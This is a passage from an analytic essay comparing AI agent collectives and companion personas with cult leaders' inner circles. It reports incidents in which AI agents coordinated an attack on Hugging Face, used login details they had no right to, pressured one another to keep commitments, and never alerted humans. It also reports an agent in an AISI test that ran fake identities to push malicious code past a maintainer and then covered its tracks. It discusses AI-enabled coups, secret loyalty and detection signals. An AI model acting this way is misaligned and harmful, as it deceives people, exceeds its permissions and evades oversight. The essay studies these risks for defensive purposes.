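The agents were trying to satisfy the test's rules, which they misunderstood, rather than carry out a leader's wish, since nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack. Early on, they had found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the scoring system to check their method. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have submitted the answers. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around the check they expected. The officials Kershaw describes could also guess wrong about what Hitler wanted, but he or someone close to him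 could correct them.

Some of the board's experiments were likely to end the run of whichever agent tried them. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to find agents with little of their budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One agent, KAM1196A, promised to take part, then tried to delay. ARVO36861B urged it to "please honor commit", arguing that its own task was already lost and that the result would help hundreds of others. KAM1196A apparently went ahead. ARVO36861B used arguments and a reminder of the promise to enforce the commitment, much as Su had sought commitments by asking each member of Sheela's group to say whether they were in.

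The agents often wrote about helping their "peers" or the "collective", and the classifier found this motive in 21 of the 100 agents it examined. One agent wrote that it should "obey collective". There is little sign of devotion to the founder or to PHASEONE[big]. It is unclear whether the agents felt any loyalty, because there is a simpler explanation for what they wrote. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were instances of the same research model, and OpenAI says it lets models delegate work to other agents in some of its training and evaluation tasks. One researcher suggested to the investigators that such training could have led the agents to treat messages on the board as instructions.

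Any agent could post under any name, which made orders hard to verify. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents started adding digital signatures that let a reader check who had written a message. At least 19 agents adopted the system and sent 429 signed messages. The signatures served the same purpose as the initials on the Guardian's Office's memos. However, at least one agent acted on a signed message apparently without checking the signature.

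Agents on the board occasionally restrained each other. One agent asked for permission to email a real person through an account it had no right to use. 38148c, which had found the Hugging Face login details, vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a person, and the first agent dropped the idea. At least one other agent decided not to join the attack. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but the investigators found only three to six that considered alerting a human to what others were doing, and none that did so. The four people who objected to Sheela's murder plan do not seem to have warned the police either.

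OpenAI describes the months before the attack in a technical report. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to agents using a software service as an improvised message board, and decided they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the importance of these messages at the time. Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's account of this failure.

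### Fake identities and a real maintainer

The agents on the message board mostly recruited other agents. Later that month, an agent in a different test tried to get help from people who did not know it was an AI.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and most came from one agent's sustained effort.

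That agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project, where anyone can propose changes but a maintainer must approve them. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. According to a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, one of the fake accounts posed as another person who supported the change. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

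The agent had no followers, so it invented supporters, presumably to make the code change look more trustworthy than it was. Scientology's Guardian's Office had planned something similar in Project Horn, which was to send out stolen tax papers with letters from an imaginary IRS employee. Neither the agent nor the maintainer acted out of attachment. The maintainer had no relationship with the agent and only had to decide whether the code was acceptable. AISI warns that in several of the 19 cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

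AISI is independent of Anthropic and OpenAI, but it was investigating a test it had designed itself. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without exceeding the intended limits. AISI is open about these choices and plans to have METR review the incident, but Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI declined interview requests. AISI calls its evidence mixed on when the agent recognised that it was dealing with real people.

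The agent had more success with other AI agents than with the maintainer. It left public messages offering to collaborate with any agents working on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts.

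## Whether companion AI lacks an inner circle, and whether devoted users could supply one

The agent in AISI's test invented supporters because it had none. A popular companion AI may have a million users who are already fond of it, but they each talk to it on their own phone. Unlike many of Rajneesh's and Asahara's followers, they don't live together, share an aim or take assignments from people they know.

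### The six tasks compared

The table sets the human circles beside a current language model that has software tools, such as a browser or an email account.

| Task | What a human circle did | What a model can do itself | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Sheela told members what Rajneesh wanted | Write to each user directly, at any hour | A user who takes the words as an instruction, and whom others trust to pass it on |
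| Planning | Kember's orders set numbered targets | Draft and revise steps, and look up public facts | Someone on the spot to find out private facts, such as a door code |
| Supply | Members provided money, guns and false papers | Order goods and services through an account | A legal identity that satisfies a bank or landlord, and hands to collect things |
| Assignment | Aum picked trusted believers who seemed suitable | Send tasks to AI agents, or post jobs for hired workers | A body, and access to places such as a workplace |
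| Concealment | Synanon's staff erased tapes | Write cover stories and run false identities online | Someone to remove physical traces |
| Enforcement | Sheela could send people away from the ranch | Praise, reproach and frequent messages | Someone who can stop a user from walking away |

An account is now the easiest of these requirements for a model to meet without help. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face found login details themselves, and the agent in AISI's test created its own false identities. For tasks that need a body, sites such as RentAHuman offer people for hire, at least for errands. A legal identity is harder to fake because banks and landlords check documents. Access to a workplace can be harder still to get. Gerald Wolfe, for example, could copy tax files on IRS machines because the IRS employed him.

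Trust is hard to buy. Wolfe accepted a felony conviction to avoid naming anyone. A devoted user might do the same for a persona, but a hired courier almost certainly would not.

### Why companion AI has no operational layer by default

A companion app may remember what a user has told it, but by default that memory stays with that user's account. Suppose the same persona tells a nurse in Leeds and a locksmith in Ohio that it needs help, and both agree. Neither instance can combine the two offers, because each has a record of only one.

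Instances of one model tend to write alike, as the Spiral Personas did, and similar text could lead many users to do the same thing, such as sign a petition. But similar text can't divide a job among users, because somebody has to keep track of who is doing what, for example that one person already has the car and another should bring the key.

Even a single user's conversations often contain little that would support a long project. In the chats behind *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from people's conversations with a companion AI over time, only 3.4 percent of users' messages depended on anything said earlier. The companion opened the exchange on 217 of 430 participant-days, so it could raise a subject unasked, as a leader can. More than half of its messages came with ready-made replies to tap, but only 33 of the 12,795 messages that users sent repeated one. People may prefer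 to type, so this doesn't test obedience, but it does show that these users rarely adopted the companion's wording as devoted followers might adopt a leader's.

Most users also don't know one another, though some meet online. Fabes (2026), in *Me and My Bot*, used several language models to sort 5,504 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI companions. Only 45 percent concerned the writer's own relationship with a bot, even though he weighted his search terms towards attachment. Devoted users could meet on these forums, but much of the discussion there is about bots in general, and moderators and researchers can read it.

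The provider has powers over a persona that no outsider had over Asahara or Dederich. It can read the conversations, change how the persona behaves, or retire the model. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company trained ChatGPT to encourage ties with other people when a user seems emotionally reliant on it, and moved some sensitive conversations to safer models. OpenAI estimated, using its own measure, that the update cut unwanted responses to emotionally reliant users by about 80 percent. *Persona Parasitology* lists the replacement of models every few months as one reason such personas might simply die out, and suggests that companies could also hold them back by changing how memory works.

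These powers matter only if the provider uses them. Google's software allegedly flagged Jonathan Gavalas's account 38 times, and nobody stepped in. If a user runs a model on their own computer, there is no provider to intervene.

Finally, companion AI has nobody to enforce loyalty. Ava Avalos could not imagine living anywhere but the ranch, and disciples who left Aum had already given it everything they owned. Closing a companion app may hurt, as the grief over GPT-4o showed, but users keep their homes, their jobs and whatever friends they had before.

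All of these obstacles depend on product design, which companies can change. An app could let instances share memories across accounts, or put several users in a group chat with one persona. An employee, or an intruder in the company's systems, could add the same hidden instruction to every conversation and so give all the instances a common aim. That person would then be the leader, and the persona would be closer to a lieutenant.

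### An illustration with a million users

A few exceptional users might serve as the missing inner circle without any change to the product. The numbers below are assumptions to illustrate the arithmetic, not estimates of real people.

Suppose a companion AI has 1,000,000 attached users and 1 in 10,000 would take a serious risk for the persona. That gives 100 willing people, who could form 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs. If users live evenly across 500 cities, each pair has a 1 in 500 chance of sharing a city, so about 10 pairs would do so on average. Suppose also that an operation needs a trait that 2 percent of people have, such as a certain kind of job. The chance that at least one of the 100 has it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent.

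| Illustrative result | 1 in 10,000 willing | 1 in 100,000 willing |
|---|---|---|
| Willing users | 100 | 10 |
| Expected same-city pairs | 9.9 | 0.09 |
| Chance that at least one has the 2 percent trait | 87% | 18% |
| Expected same-city pairs in which at least one person has the trait | 0.39 | 0.004 |
| Chance that one particular city has any willing user | 18% | 2% |

If the share of willing users falls tenfold, the number of willing people also falls tenfold, but the number of pairs falls about a hundredfold. A companion with slightly devoted users could therefore have many lone volunteers before it had a single team.

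The last two rows of the table are less alarming than the first three. An operation usually needs particular people in a particular place, however many willing people there may be elsewhere. People can travel, as the two men from Synanon did when they drove hundreds of miles to Paul Morantz's house, but access to a specific workplace is much harder to get. If only 1 person in 100,000 has access to the right office, the chance that one of the 100 does is about 0.1 percent.

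Real populations are also spread unevenly, which raises the number of pairs. If one large city held a tenth of all users, it alone would contain about 50 pairs of willing users in the first case. Forums also raise the number, because people who meet on one can plan something together without living in the same city.

The arithmetic leaves out how anyone would find the 100. They don't know about each other, and no instance has a list of them. If a persona asked users at random, it would have to ask 10,000 people for every one who agreed. If 1 in 1,000 of those asked complained in public, there would be ten complaints per recruit. But a persona could be selective, because each instance can read its own user's messages. If it asked only users whose messages suggested great devotion, and 1 in 100 of those agreed, the same complaint rate would produce one complaint for every ten recruits.

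Sheela could list 24 people she thought strong enough to guard Rajneesh because she and her staff saw them every day. For companion AI, the provider is best placed to make such a list.

### How the assumptions compare with the data

A million attached users is a reasonable assumption for the largest services. OpenAI estimated that around 0.15 percent of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of "potentially heightened" emotional attachment to it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at more than 800 million people a week, so 0.15 percent would be about 1.2 million. OpenAI warns that such rare cases are hard to count and that its method deliberately accepts some false positives, so the real number could be well above or below this estimate.

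Surveys give much larger figures because they cover milder forms of attachment. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27 percent of American adults who use the internet have social or emotional interactions with AI. Of those, 31 percent considered their chatbot a friend, or about 8 percent of all adult internet users. In a British survey, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 20.2 percent of people had tried an AI companion, but only 7.6 percent of that group, or about 1.5 percent of all respondents, used one daily. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic classed 2.9 percent of conversations with its Claude models as emotional, and cites a survey in which 16 percent of American adults had used AI for companionship.

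If "attached" means calling a chatbot a friend, far more than a million users are attached, but most would surely do nothing risky for it. A wider definition therefore raises the first number in the illustration and lowers the second.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence that a minority of users accounts for most emotional use, in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Every day they identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most messages in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, and they kept tracking everyone who had ever made the list. Software then checked the conversations of about 6,000 of these heavy users for signs such as affectionate language or pet names. Even in this group, most people almost never showed most of the signs. The signs appeared regularly only in the tenth of users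 who showed them most, and a few of those users showed them in more than half of their conversations.

Later work also found very uneven use. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) draws on chat histories from 130 users of the companion services Character.AI and Replika. Users averaged 439 turns of conversation, but the median was 47, so a few people must have talked far more than the rest. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that use of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a general assistant, was uneven too. Most people used it on only a few days, while a minority came back again and again.

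Heavy users are not necessarily devoted, however. In a survey by Phang and colleagues, heavy users were only slightly more likely than ordinary ones to call ChatGPT a friend. Signs of affection mostly stayed level or declined over time, although they increased in a small group. *From Reliance to Overreliance* set aside 41 transcripts, about a quarter of those sorted, because they contained only role-played stories. Someone who spends hundreds of hours writing a romance with a chatbot may regard the chatbot as a writing tool.

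Phang and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial, which 981 people completed. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, but a few used it far more, and the heaviest users became more emotionally dependent on it and socialised less. The researchers didn't assign people to heavy use, and lonely people may have chatted more, so the trial can't show that the chatting caused the dependence.

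Nobody has measured how many attached users would run a serious risk for a persona. The closest evidence on whether users act comes from Sharma and colleagues, who had language models rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 2,000 conversations (0.048 percent) showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and some of these users had acted on it. In 0.018 percent, the user seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. These percentages are shares of conversations rather than users, and sending such a message is much less serious than committing a crime. The study also excluded conversations in which users showed malicious intent, which would have removed some of the most relevant ones.

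The campaign for GPT-4o offers another rough comparison. About thirty people came to the vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters when more than 20,000 had signed the main petition, roughly one attendee for every 700 signatories. Many signatories lived too far away to attend. But the vigil was legal, public and over in an evening, so willingness to risk prison must be much rarer. The rate could be 1 in 10,000, or 1 in a million, which would leave a single willing person.

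### What it would mean to depend on such users

If a persona came to rely on a few devoted users, those users could gain power over it in the ways lieutenants gained power over human leaders.

A user could become the only channel between a persona and other people. This is already possible when the persona exists only in one user's long chat history, and it may become possible with GPT-4o once only old logs remain. Rajneesh could end Sheela's monopoly on speaking for him by speaking in public again. A companion can message its own user, but it can't tell the user's friends that the user has misquoted it unless somebody gives it its own account.

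A user could also steer the persona, since language models tend to agree with the person they are talking to. Sharma and colleagues found that when conversations risked distorting a user's view of reality, the user usually took an active part. Users most often sought out the distortion and built on it, and models most often contributed by flattering them with agreement. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than others.

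A devoted user who wanted to burgle an office would probably not need an order from the persona. He could keep asking leading questions until it approved, then show his friends the screenshot. Sheela used her tape of Rajneesh in a similar way, but Rajneesh had views of his own and could have refused, while a persona's views may change with the wording of the question. Followers who obeyed the screenshot would in practice be obeying the user, which would make him their leader rather than a lieutenant. Truth Terminal's direction similarly comes mostly from Andy Ayrey.

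The simplest danger is exposure, because a persona's messages are in writing and the user can hand them to a reporter or the police. Newsday reports that AI companies often keep customers' conversations and that law enforcement agencies have started to ask for them. A leader who wants deniability can talk privately in a cabin or a limousine, but a hosted companion has no similar option because even its hints leave a written record.

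Devoted users may also be unreliable helpers. *Persona Parasitology* raises the possibility of personas that make users as dedicated as possible while leaving them able to function. That would be hard to do. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and said that some people fall into more than one of its risk groups. Someone who believes that federal agents are following him may be willing to do almost anything, but he is poorly suited to a plan that requires patience and clear-headed reports of what went wrong.

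### Persuading strangers and keeping a circle

AI systems have become very good at persuading strangers, so recruiting might no longer seem difficult. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. The AI shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers.

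Speed seems to explain most of the advantage. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

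The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

Most of these effects wore off. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, the shift among those who had discussed policy with the AI 5 to 10 months earlier had fallen to 1.9 points, from 12.9 right after the conversation. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Giving away part of a bonus received minutes earlier is also a much smaller step than what a lieutenant does. A lieutenant has to act when the leader is absent, sometimes weeks later and at serious personal sacrifice.

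The experiments also paired strangers for a few minutes, whereas a companion can talk to the same person every day and renew the effect before it fades. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as an open question and note that messages between friends can be unusually effective. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people who talked with a language model over several sessions felt closer to it over time and told it more about themselves, though the researchers could not tell whether one caused the other. Still, a persona that someone has confided in for a year may have more influence than any canvasser, so the fading of effects among strangers is only weakly reassuring.

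But a companion that persuades a hundred people separately doesn't have an inner circle, however strong its influence on each of them. In Aum and in Sheela's group, members kept one another committed. Private chats don't create such ties between followers, so someone would have to bring the users together before those ties could form.

### Helpers who can refuse

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a different danger, in which the leader is human and the lieutenants are AI systems. People who wanted to seize a country illegally have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse, stall or warn others. If AI systems can do the work instead, a head of state or the head of an AI company might need very few people. Davidson and his coauthors are especially worried about systems that somebody has secretly trained to be loyal to one person.

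Some evidence supports part of this argument. Language models obeyed instructions to cheat more readily than people did, and investigators found no agent that warned a human about the attack on Hugging Face. But companies can train models to refuse and can apply that training to every copy at once, which nobody can do with an army.

The two worries have opposite implications for the value of human helpers. A companion AI that needs people for physical work is safer because they may refuse, although the members who objected to the plan to kill Charles Turner do not seem to have warned the police. If AI agents, hired workers and eventually robots take over more of that work, the lack of an inner circle will matter less. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes the greater danger, since it concerns people who already control governments or powerful technology. Devoted chatbot users would add little to a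 coup, but they matter more for crimes that one or two people can commit, where a leader needs someone to go to a particular address.

Secret loyalty could link the two dangers. If a company insider trained a popular companion to serve him, its instances would share an aim without needing to communicate. He might also find the most devoted users through the company's data, and they would help him while believing they were serving the persona. But someone who relies on an AI instead of human aides has few people to check whether the AI is doing what he wants.

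### Signs to look for

Attachment alone is a poor warning sign because it is so common. If OpenAI's figure of 1.2 million attached users is right and 100 of them were willing to take serious risks, that would be one in 12,000. A provider that treated every attached user as a suspect would harass many harmless people and would still be unlikely to find the willing ones.

Sharma and colleagues use more precise scales, rating a conversation from "none" to "severe" on attachment and on authority projection, which means treating the AI as a superior. In severe authority projection, a user calls the AI master or guru and submits to it completely. Of the four risk factors they studied, these two had the strongest links with signs that a conversation had changed what someone believed or did. Severe authority projection is also rare, which makes it more useful for a search.

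The scales rate one conversation at a time, so they would miss a slow change from affection to obedience. OpenAI has worked on "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. They cover self-harm and harm to other people. A provider looking for an operational layer would have to go further and compare different users' accounts. Some patterns would deserve a closer look in the logs:

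- a user who asks for step-by-step instructions and then reports back from a real place
- a persona that names a private person or address and tells the user to keep it from family or friends
- several accounts in which the same target, date or unusual instruction appears
- text from one user's persona that other users paste into their own chats as orders
- one user who asks the persona to approve a plan and keeps rephrasing until it does

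The first two describe a lone actor such as Gavalas, and the next two would be signs that users had begun to act together. The last suggests a user is using the persona to authorise his own wishes.

Researchers outside the companies can see only public forums and the chats that users choose to share. Studies such as Fabes's sort posts by topic and emotion, and could also record who gives instructions. The main sign of an inner circle would be a user who claims to speak for a persona, especially if others start asking that user what the persona wants when they could ask their own chatbot. Other signs would be ranks that one user awards to another, penalties for leaving, and invitations to continue a discussion in private. None of these proves a crime, since many churches and gaming groups have all three.

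Comparing accounts also intrudes on users' privacy. According to Newsday, nearly 4 in 10 people who use chatbots for emotional or social reasons have told them things they would not tell another person. Sharma and colleagues protected users by having software read the conversations and describe them only in groups. This works well for research, but a provider could not use it to identify a user who is about to drive to an airport. To find that person, the provider has to link warning signs to an account and let somebody read the messages. It could limit the intrusion by doing so only when several signs appear together, but it might then act too late.
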